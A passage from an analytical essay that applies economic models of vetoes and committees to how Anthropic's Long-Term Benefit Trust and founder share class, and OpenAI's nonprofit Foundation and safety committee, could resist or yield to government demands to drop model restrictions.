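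These results assume that the principal would rather approve any serious proposal than do nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the projects would seriously harm her. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. Directors can do the same with a government demand, by refusing consent until they have seen the demand in writing and counsel's advice on it. A veto is therefore more useful to a poorly informed person than a right to choose the best answer. But the veto holder still needs evidence they can check, and the government may have classified it.

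Information alone may not be enough either, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when they dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

### The veto arithmetic

If one person might make the wrong decision, a company can require others to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, calculated how this affects mistakes. In their model, each committee member is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one, and a project goes ahead if at least k of the n members approve. If all n must approve and their mistakes are independent, the chance of approval is pⁿ, where p is the chance that one member approves. Requiring more approvals lets fewer bad projects through but also blocks more good ones.

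The probabilities in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a single decider gives in to an improper demand, one the company ought to refuse, with probability 0.5. If three independent veto holders, each with that same probability of giving in, must all agree to comply, the company gives in with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Suppose each would also wrongly block a proper demand with probability 0.1. All three approve it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the chance of wrongful refusal rises from 0.1 with one decider to 0.271 with three.

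| Whose consent the company needs to comply | Chance of giving in to an improper demand | Chance of refusing a proper demand |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Any two of three | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.271 |

Requiring two of three people to approve compliance makes mistaken refusals rare, but it protects against improper demands no better than a single decider does, because each person in this example is as likely to yield to one as to resist. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, requiring all three to approve would be better than requiring two only if more than about 39% of demands were improper. If 10% were improper, wrongful compliance would have to do nearly six times as much harm as wrongful refusal for requiring all three to be better.

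Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation should require more approvals when the proposals it receives are worse. So a developer might reasonably require three approvals before it removes a restriction on autonomous weapons, but only the general counsel's approval before it answers a routine subpoena.

More reviewers also take more time. If the three review a demand one after another and stop at the first refusal, they conduct an average of 1.75 reviews for an improper demand and 2.71 for a proper one. Reviewing in sequence takes somewhat less work than three simultaneous reviews but more time, so a company facing a short deadline should ask all three at once.

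The calculation assumes that people stay equally careful when others are also checking. Aghion and Tirole point out that when several owners share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the rest. If this led each veto holder to give in with probability 0.8, the company would give in with probability 0.512, slightly more often than one careful person would.

### When veto holders are not independent

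Suppose one of the three veto holders can dismiss the other two and choose their replacements. She can then replace anyone who objects to complying, so the company complies whenever she wants it to, and the probability of compliance returns to 0.5. She may not have to dismiss anyone, since people who want to keep their jobs can guess what she wants.

A single threat can have a similar effect. Officials who threaten to shut a company out of defence work put pressure on everyone who cares about its future. If the threat sways either all three veto holders or none of them, the probability that all three give in is again 0.5. If they respond together like this in half of all cases and decide independently in the other half, the probability is 0.3125.

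A company in this position could be worse off than with one decider if fear made all three give in together while their honest doubts about proper demands remained independent. It would then give in to half of all improper demands and still refuse 27% of proper ones.

Veto holders who think alike also add little. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) calls a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change a "veto player". He argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally. Officials would therefore find a divided board easier to move than a united one, because they need to persuade only enough directors for a majority.

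*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) argues that a veto player whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference, because any change the others accept will suit that player too. In France, for example, the president must sign government ordinances, a form of decree, but this is a real obstacle only when the president belongs to the opposition rather than the parliamentary majority. Similarly, a trustee's veto provides no protection if the trustee always agrees with the chief executive.

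Evidence from legislatures broadly supports the theory. Tsebelis reports that sixteen European countries passed fewer significant labour laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically. He also describes how the European Community replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting on many matters after 1987, then passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. The new voting rule was probably not the only cause, since the member governments had already agreed they wanted a single market. Companies also differ from legislatures because a board can often change its own rules quickly.

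### Four conditions for an effective veto

A veto is likely to protect a company only if it meets four conditions. Someone other than the chief executive must appoint and remove the veto holders. It must be impossible to sway all of them with a single threat. They must learn about the demand in time to veto it. The company must also have a rule for what happens if they disagree.

Separate appointment matters because people tend to appoint those who agree with them, and because it reduces dependence on one person's judgement. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A very capable person at the top improves many appointments, and a poor one presumably makes as many worse. Removal has to be separate too, because a chief executive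 who can dismiss an independently chosen trustee has the same power over that trustee as one who appointed them.

A company can more easily avoid exposing all its deciders to the same threat when the threat is personal. Officials have less to use against a veto holder who has no security clearance to lose, no shares in the company and no other business with the government. A committee of directors who all hold clearances is more vulnerable, because one department may control all of them. Threats to the whole company are harder to confine to some directors, because every director has a duty to consider them. Schelling mentions that assigning watchmen in random pairs makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats. A developer could similarly draw the reviewers of each demand at random from a larger panel, so that officials would not know in advance whom to pressure.

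Veto holders need information from someone besides the chief executive before the negotiations end. In Tsebelis's model, a player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick the outcome it likes best among those the others would accept. A chief executive who negotiates alone with officials and then presents a finished contract has that advantage. The general counsel could reduce it by reporting each serious demand directly to the veto holders when it arrives.

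To block a government demand, the veto must also cover every way of complying with it. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from France's right-wing government, its majority introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, engineers could bypass trustees who can veto only contract terms by retraining the model to remove a restriction.

The last condition is what happens if the deciders cannot agree, because a veto preserves the status quo. If the Pentagon proposes a new contract term, the old terms continue until everyone agrees to change them, so a veto helps those who want to refuse. But if the military already uses a model and the company wants to withdraw it, any one decider can block the withdrawal and keep the model in service. If the government issues a binding order, failing to agree by the deadline may itself count as disobedience.

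Under a sensible rule, the developer would refuse optional terms by default and obey binding orders under protest while its counsel asked a court to suspend them. Any default favours whoever prefers its outcome. Schelling notes that a party who prefers the status quo may be able to win by being unavailable, so a veto holder who wanted to refuse a contract could do so by missing the meeting. The rule should therefore name a substitute for anyone absent.

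Absences can also turn a majority requirement into a veto. Suppose a charter requires a majority of all seven directors, and three lack the clearance to hear a demand. The remaining four must then all agree, so each has a veto that the drafters may never have intended. Tsebelis describes the same problem in the European Parliament, where some votes need a majority of all members. If a third of them are away, the measure needs three-quarters of those present.

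Frequent deadlock can weaken a veto over time. Tsebelis expects that when a political system cannot act, judges and bureaucrats will make more of the decisions themselves, and in some cases the government or regime will fall. He also argues that bureaucrats can play several veto players against each other. By analogy, executives who rarely get consent may start making informal concessions without asking for it, and owners may abolish the veto.

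### Why resisting officials and restraining leaders can conflict

A board worried about coercion might want a stubborn chief executive who is hard to dismiss. In the arithmetic above, one person who gives in to improper demands with probability 0.125 is as likely to resist them as three ordinary veto holders combined. Officials also cannot pressure such a leader through nervous directors or investors.

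Voters may make a similar choice. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), a study of coercive influence on politicians, suggests that a rational public may choose "strong" leaders and ignore bad press about their private lives. That may be reasonable if some of the accusations are attempts at coercion. But people who learn to dismiss false accusations may dismiss true ones too, which would benefit a captured leader.

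Favours complicate the choice further. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead" in Spanish; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that can both bribe officials and punish them. In the model, immunity from corruption charges makes corruption less frequent if the judiciary is weak, presumably because outsiders can no longer threaten officials with false charges. A developer could offer its chief executive similar protection by guaranteeing their job and covering their legal costs. But if the courts can reliably tell true charges from false ones, that protection would mostly help a chief executive who had done something wrong.

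Protecting leaders from bribery can expose them to more threats. *Plata y Plomo* (2026) examined Italian municipalities where the pay of cabinet members rose. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and criminals attacked them more often. The American Economic Association summarises the finding as a shift from bribery to violence. Government officials use different methods from criminal gangs and face legal limits that gangs ignore, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about AI developers. The logic may still apply, since officials who cannot win over a chief executive with a subsidy have more reason to threaten them.

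A leader's personal power protects the company only against pressure the leader wants to resist. A founder secure enough to defy the Pentagon could also drop a safety restriction for private gain, and nobody in the company could prevent it.

Schelling describes several devices that avoid this problem by taking the choice away from the person under pressure. Some trucks have locks that the driver does not control and signs that say so. The signs discourage robbers, and the locks would also stop a dishonest driver. A compulsory secret ballot protects voters from intimidation and makes it hard for them to sell their votes. If a developer's chief executive cannot waive a restriction, officials gain nothing by frightening or bribing that person.

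Some person or body must still be able to change the restriction when circumstances change, and officials will turn to them next. Dividing the power among several veto holders who meet the four conditions makes improper compliance less likely. But if a leader wants to defy a lawful subpoena to hide a mistake, each additional veto gives another person a way to block disclosure, so the rule on binding orders has to override the vetoes.

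## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and founders who hold the votes

Anthropic meets the first of those four conditions on paper, because a trust that its chief executive does not control elects and removes most of its directors. Its co-founders control the outcome of most matters that other shareholders vote on. Executives, not the trust or the founders' voting company, answer government demands, and the board can overrule the executives. The trust and the founders therefore matter mainly through the directors they choose and how quickly they can replace those directors.

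### How the trust elects directors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Morley and colleagues, the company's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that few laws yet constrained the companies building it. They wanted to commit the company to safety and still make profits for investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company changed its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T stock, which is reserved for the trust.

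Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove a fixed group of directors. It carries no claim on profits and, according to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, no vote on the matters that go to shareholders generally. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and was to gain a second and a third as time passed or as the company raised more money. Since February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be able to fill a majority of the board alone.

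The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows in which trustees serve a goal rather than particular people. Its goal is to make sure Anthropic combines profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. This trust has no beneficiaries, so its agreement lets Anthropic enforce it, along with groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Trustees who removed directors over a government demand could therefore be sued by the company they were trying to restrain.

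Anthropic picked the first five trustees. The trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing anyone, and Zinner reports that they must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. These rules let the founders object to a candidate but not block one.

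Four of the trust's five seats were filled when the company went public. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Stubbs. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

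Anthropic stresses that trustees own no equity and take no share of its profits, which removes one reason to favour a lucrative government contract. But a trustee may hope to work for the company one day, as Cuéllar's move suggests. Officials may also have some leverage over trustees. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Fontaine's think tank works on the same subject. Both men could probably judge a Pentagon demand better than most people, but the Pentagon could also damage their professional relationships.

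### What the trust cannot do

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to train, deploy and restrict Claude. The trustees therefore have no power to grant or refuse an official's demand for unrestricted use of Claude.

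Kahn says the trustees advise leadership on major decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks, and they receive the company's reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before release. These reports would help trustees judge a demand to remove a safeguard, but trustees would not learn from them that officials had made one.

It is also unclear when executives must ask the board. The law professor Kevin Frazier said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Under Delaware's default rule, the chief executive therefore answers officials unless the board steps in.

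A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust has a stronger power to block important decisions. Class T has no general vote, so any such power probably comes from special protections in the charter or the trust's agreements with the company, or from the directors the trust elects. It would be a mistake to read this power as a veto over contracts.

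The charter in force before the share offering required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The warning would presumably give the trustees time to act through their directors.

How much this helps depends on what officials want. If the Pentagon asked for a copy of Claude's weights to run on its own computers, Anthropic might well have to warn the trust before delivering them. If it asked Anthropic to delete two restrictions from a contract, as Hegseth did, Anthropic would not be handing over a model, so this provision would not entitle the trustees to notice. If a request were classified, trustees without security clearances could not read it.

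### Who owns the company and who votes

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November. The offering has closed, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from it and a concurrent private sale. The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A stock | Yes |
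| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Electing and removing most directors | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors whom the trust does not. With 50.1% of it, the Founder LLC can win these votes even if every other shareholder opposes it. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its stated reason was that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to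 control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member. Issuing more stock does not dilute the LLC's share, and the founders keep their votes no matter how much of their other stock they give away. Each has pledged to donate 80% of it.

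A majority of the founders decides how the LLC votes. If there is no majority, Lichtenberg explains, the LLC's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The LLC's share of the vote lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days.

This arrangement gives some protection against pressure on one person. If officials frightened Dario Amodei into backing a particular vote, three more founders would still have to agree. But the seven built the company together, two of them are siblings, and a threat to Anthropic's survival would affect all of them at once. A split among the founders would also leave the decision to public shareholders, who may worry more about a lost contract than about how the military uses Claude.

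Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Both companies sell to the US government, so voting rights would have given officials another way to put pressure on Anthropic, and contracts may still give them one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes terms, found in documents filed with the prospectus, that let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's purchases at the closing met part of its commitment, leaving $10 billion for later.

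Anthropic also has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026. Nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. If a government threat drove away enough customers, the company could lose outside funding as well as sales while still owing that money. The cash from the offering makes that less likely in the short run. Zinner also cautions that the fact that suppliers have contractual rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

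### The board's empty seat

According to loops, six of the board's seven seats were filled in early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders, who were earlier investors with special rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not yet replaced him.

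So the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not fully used it. Narasimhan joined in April, so the trust's directors apparently outnumbered the rest for only a few weeks before Kreps left. With three directors on each side, the chief executive could break ties under the pre-offering charter if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

Suppose the trust's three directors voted to refuse a government demand and the other three voted to accept it. Dario Amodei would break the tie with a second vote. If Kreps's successor were in place and voted with the trust's other directors, they would win 4–3. An empty seat can therefore give the chief executive control of an evenly divided board that was meant to supervise him.

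Under the conflict rule, a chief executive might lose the casting vote after accepting a personal favour from officials or being threatened by prosecutors, but only if the other directors knew about the favour or threat. Anthropic planned a new charter for the offering, which may have changed the tie-break.

The offering also strengthened the founders' position on the board. Before it, preferred investors chose one of the seven directors. Now the general vote fills all three seats outside the trust's control, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. The investors' director could have questioned a refusal that cost the company too much or a deal that looked too convenient for the chief executive. Anyone in that seat now needs the founders' support to keep it.

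Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Neither is an employee or a founder, and the trust elected both, so they are well placed to review a demand that worries the company's staff. The committee's name alone does not give it power over such demands. If the board granted it that power, both members would have to agree before the committee could approve compliance.

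Officials could try to influence both members. Novartis needs regulators' approval to sell its drugs in the United States, so an official could put pressure on Narasimhan without mentioning Anthropic. Liddell's White House experience could help the board tell a serious threat from a bluff, but it could also make him more reluctant to fight former colleagues in public. None of this shows that either man would give in.

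Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally expects listed companies to have independent directors choose board candidates, but it exempts "controlled companies", where one holder controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, so the independent trust's power allows a founder to sit on the committee that reviews nominations. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the natural person for other directors to approach if they think the Amodeis have kept a demand from them.

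### The vote that can override the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on one with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. The three lawyers called this last route a failsafe for investors and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

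*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier charter, tied changes in the trust's charter rights to a "Transfer Approval Threshold". By October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting its Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. He concluded that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

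The offering appears to have given the founders and employees a central role in overriding the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, so the founders' 50.1% is evidently not enough by itself. The employees' role fits Popular AI's description of Class E stock, which lets employees vote on specified protections but not on ordinary business.

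Mowshowitz's list of main findings does not give the percentage of the vote needed for an override, and the difficulty of an override depends heavily on that figure. As an illustration, if ending the trust took two-thirds of the general vote, the Founder LLC would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of all Class A votes. If it took 85%, the LLC would need about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders own roughly 240 million Class A shares each, which would supply some of those votes.

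If a separate employee vote were required, with a majority of Class E votes needed to approve any change, employees could keep the trust in place even if every founder and public shareholder wanted to end it. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated mission and might refuse to abolish a trust that had just stopped a dangerous concession. But executives hire and dismiss employees, and many employees own stock that would fall in value during a long fight with the government. Employees could also side with the founders because they thought the trustees were wrong.

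Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the October filing, and a later version included the charter the company had used while private. Anthropic may not have published the trust agreement, the Founder LLC agreement or a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. Loops suggests that the voting agreement could require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the right to elect four directors may give the trust less power than it seems to.

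### How a three-day ultimatum would move through the company

Suppose an official calls Dario Amodei and gives him three days to drop a restriction on Claude. The head of policy may hear of the demand at the same time, and the general counsel sees it when someone asks for legal advice. The other directors learn of it if one of these people tells them. Dropping the restriction would change contract terms, which does not obviously trigger the duty to warn the trust.

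If Amodei wants to refuse a demand, as he did in February, the trust's directors could support him. But four of them voting together could also order him to accept it, or dismiss him if he would not. Officials who cannot persuade the chief executive therefore have a reason to approach those directors.

If Amodei wants to comply with the demand, four trust-elected directors could stop him, but only if all four seats are filled and they hear about it in time. They could meet by telephone that evening. If one seat were empty and the board split evenly, Amodei could use his casting vote to go ahead, if the new charter still gives him one.

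The trustees get involved only if they disagree with their directors' actions. With four trustees in office, a majority is three. Delaware law lets shareholders act by written consent instead of at a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If Anthropic's charter allows this, the trustees could in principle remove and replace a director on the same day.

The trustees would need a replacement ready, because if the trust has three of six directors and removes one, it has two of five, and the directors the founders elect hold a majority. One of the seats requires additional approval, which could slow an appointment further. The trustees may not act quickly either, since by early October they had left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. A new director would then have to understand the demand, the legal advice and the company's options before Friday.

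The trust is better suited to changing, over a year, how Anthropic responds to demands. Trustees who disliked one concession could choose directors who would oppose the next. They could also fill the vacancy before a dispute begins and ask candidates how they would handle an ultimatum.

In response, four of the seven founders can decide who fills the three board seats the trust does not elect, but they cannot use the general vote to remove the trust's directors. The founders can also ask employees to help them override the trust, though that would probably take longer than the ultimatum allows, because Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting. Their fastest response would be to threaten to resign, which could frighten directors who doubted that the company could manage without them.

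Founders who run the company also control much of what the trustees know. They speak to officials and supervise the staff who carry out a contract, so the trustees could have the power to replace directors without knowing that they needed to use it.

### Whether the trust is powerless

Critics doubted the trust before the founders acquired their special share. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected in 2024 that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The worry then was that a company that needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google might never let trustees act against those investors' wishes.

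Some of that criticism has since weakened. The trust gained more seats, and a later update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* welcomed the published timetable but kept the objection about investors' power. The commentary on the earlier charter found protections consistent with a real attempt to give the trust some independence. Amazon and Google now hold stock that carries no general voting rights, so they could not simply outvote the trustees.

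The harder objection now is that the trustees may hesitate to use their power against a popular chief executive if the founders can end the trust with employees' support. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees may have helped find people who cared about the mission, or people unlikely to challenge the founders.

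Mowshowitz instead complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current members have run charities, advised on foreign policy, managed a central bank and led scientific projects. That experience could help them resist officials, because they do not need a background in machine learning to recognise an abusive threat. It would help them less if officials claimed that a requested change to Claude was technically harmless.

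Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and says the rules for changing its structure preserve flexibility if circumstances change. The lawyers who drafted it say they wanted trustees to have some independence but also work closely with the company, and they gave shareholders an override in case the trustees misused an untested power. The override is a reasonable safeguard against reckless trustees, because a trust that nobody could remove would be dangerous if officials or a faction captured it.

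It answers the charge of secrecy less well. Neither the public nor the officials the trust might deter can judge how durable it is without knowing the exact vote needed to override it and the agreements behind that vote. Publishing these details would show officials whom to pressure, but they can already work out most of that from the prospectus. It would also let employees see what their Class E votes could do before founders asked them to use those votes against the trust.

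## OpenAI: a nonprofit parent above the company

OpenAI also has a body above its company board, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. State officials can go to court to enforce the charity's purpose. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so few of them bring a separate view to a government demand.

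### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, capped their returns and kept the nonprofit in control. In 2024 it proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Both attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and the nonprofit was still in control when OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025.

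The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock called Class N, not from the size of its stake. It started with a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, while Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Class N gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI does not call the removal power "sole", so other shareholders may also have it.

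On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. It chooses the company's whole board, and under the memorandum, the Foundation's own directors decide whether to give up the Class N stock.

But unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a lot of money at stake. It became the largest US charity in 2026, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that is presumably OpenAI stock, so an official who threatens the company's sales also threatens the money that funds the Foundation's grants.

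Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment. If those two wanted to replace the company's directors for giving in to a government demand, they would need four more votes for a majority of the Foundation's board, all from people who were on the company's board when it gave in.

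### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board already had power over the chief executive in November 2023, when it had six members. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company.

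Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

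OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up the following year.

The directors had the formal authority to remove Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for the new board found that they had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. But they lacked real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board lacks it because it knows too little to choose and so approves the proposals it receives. OpenAI's directors made a choice but could not make it last, because the company depended on staff who could leave and on an investor that was ready to hire them. Information still mattered, because the directors explained so little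 in public that employees had few reasons to trust them over Altman.

Stavros Gadinis (2026), in Fortune's *Musk vs. Altman*, calls the episode the clearest evidence that capital beats a nonprofit's charter. That is a fair reading of Microsoft's part. The employees' motives are harder to separate, because many were loyal to Altman but also owned equity, and a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

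A board that dismissed a popular chief executive for giving in to officials could face the same staff revolt that OpenAI's board faced in November 2023. But no official had demanded anything then, so the episode doesn't show how a nonprofit board would behave under government pressure. If the chief executive was about to drop a restriction on weapons, staff might side with the directors, and a threat by 700 people to resign would then help the company refuse. Staff might instead press the company to comply, to protect their shares. They also couldn't avoid a US government demand by moving to Microsoft, as they threatened to do in 2023, because Microsoft is an American company too.

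### Which terms could reach a government demand

After Altman's return, the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced that May. The committee was weak at first because it could only make recommendations to the full board and Altman was a member. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Kolter became chair.

In the same month, the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution, and the recapitalisation preserved that authority. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's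 actions on safety and security, consistent with practice before the recapitalisation.

None of the terms agreed with either state mentions a government demand. Several could still apply to one.

| Agreed term | Government demand it could reach | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Any demand the company's board decides | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are on that board |
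| The company's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security matters | A threat to revenue unless the company removes a safeguard | OpenAI has not published what counts as safety and security |
| The committee approves the company's safety and security actions | A request for a model with fewer safeguards | The contract is unpublished and may not cover limits on surveillance |
| The committee can halt releases | A request for a new model before testing ends | It cannot force a release that officials want to stop |
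| The Foundation must consent to a sale of material assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, to new shares that elect directors | A forced sale, or a government stake with votes | It probably does not cover ordinary contracts |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission | An ultimatum to hand over control | The attorney general receives notice, not a veto |

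The mission-only rule could do the most to help directors refuse. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance several interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission. If officials threatened to blacklist the company unless it removed a safeguard, the directors could not give in merely to protect the share price. They could still argue that a ruined company cannot serve humanity, which would allow them to take the threat into account.

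The committee's remit depends on what "safety and security" means. A weapon that fires without human involvement raises an obvious safety question. Mass surveillance by a model that works as intended is more naturally a civil liberties question, so the company's executives could argue that it lies outside the remit. Officials might argue that "security" includes national security and so supports their demand. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance by two advocacy groups, says that OpenAI has never explained how it reads the phrase, and asks whether the committee reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

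The committee's power to halt releases might let it keep an untested model from the military, but it would not help against a demand to withdraw a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Officials who wanted a model withheld could even ask the committee to use this power for them.

The 21-day notice works more like Schelling's commitments. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so Altman and the Foundation cannot waive the delay to meet a Friday deadline. The notice requirement covers control of the company, its mission, the rights attached to Class N stock and the location of its headquarters, but not changes to a customer's usage terms.

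Kolter is also better informed than Anthropic's trustees. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. Christiano attends board meetings as a non-voting observer. But if an official calls Altman and Altman doesn't tell the board, neither of them will learn of the call through the board. Their rights also don't give them security clearances.

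A share offering could change some of this. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but had not settled on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) mentions a possible listing in 2027. The prospectus does not appear to have been made public, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive an offering.

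The government might also become a shareholder. *Not For Private Gain* describes a proposal by OpenAI that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. If OpenAI issued new shares with the right to vote for directors, the Foundation would have to consent. Shares without that right would probably not need its approval, but they would still give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates and buys from.

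### What the Musk trial established

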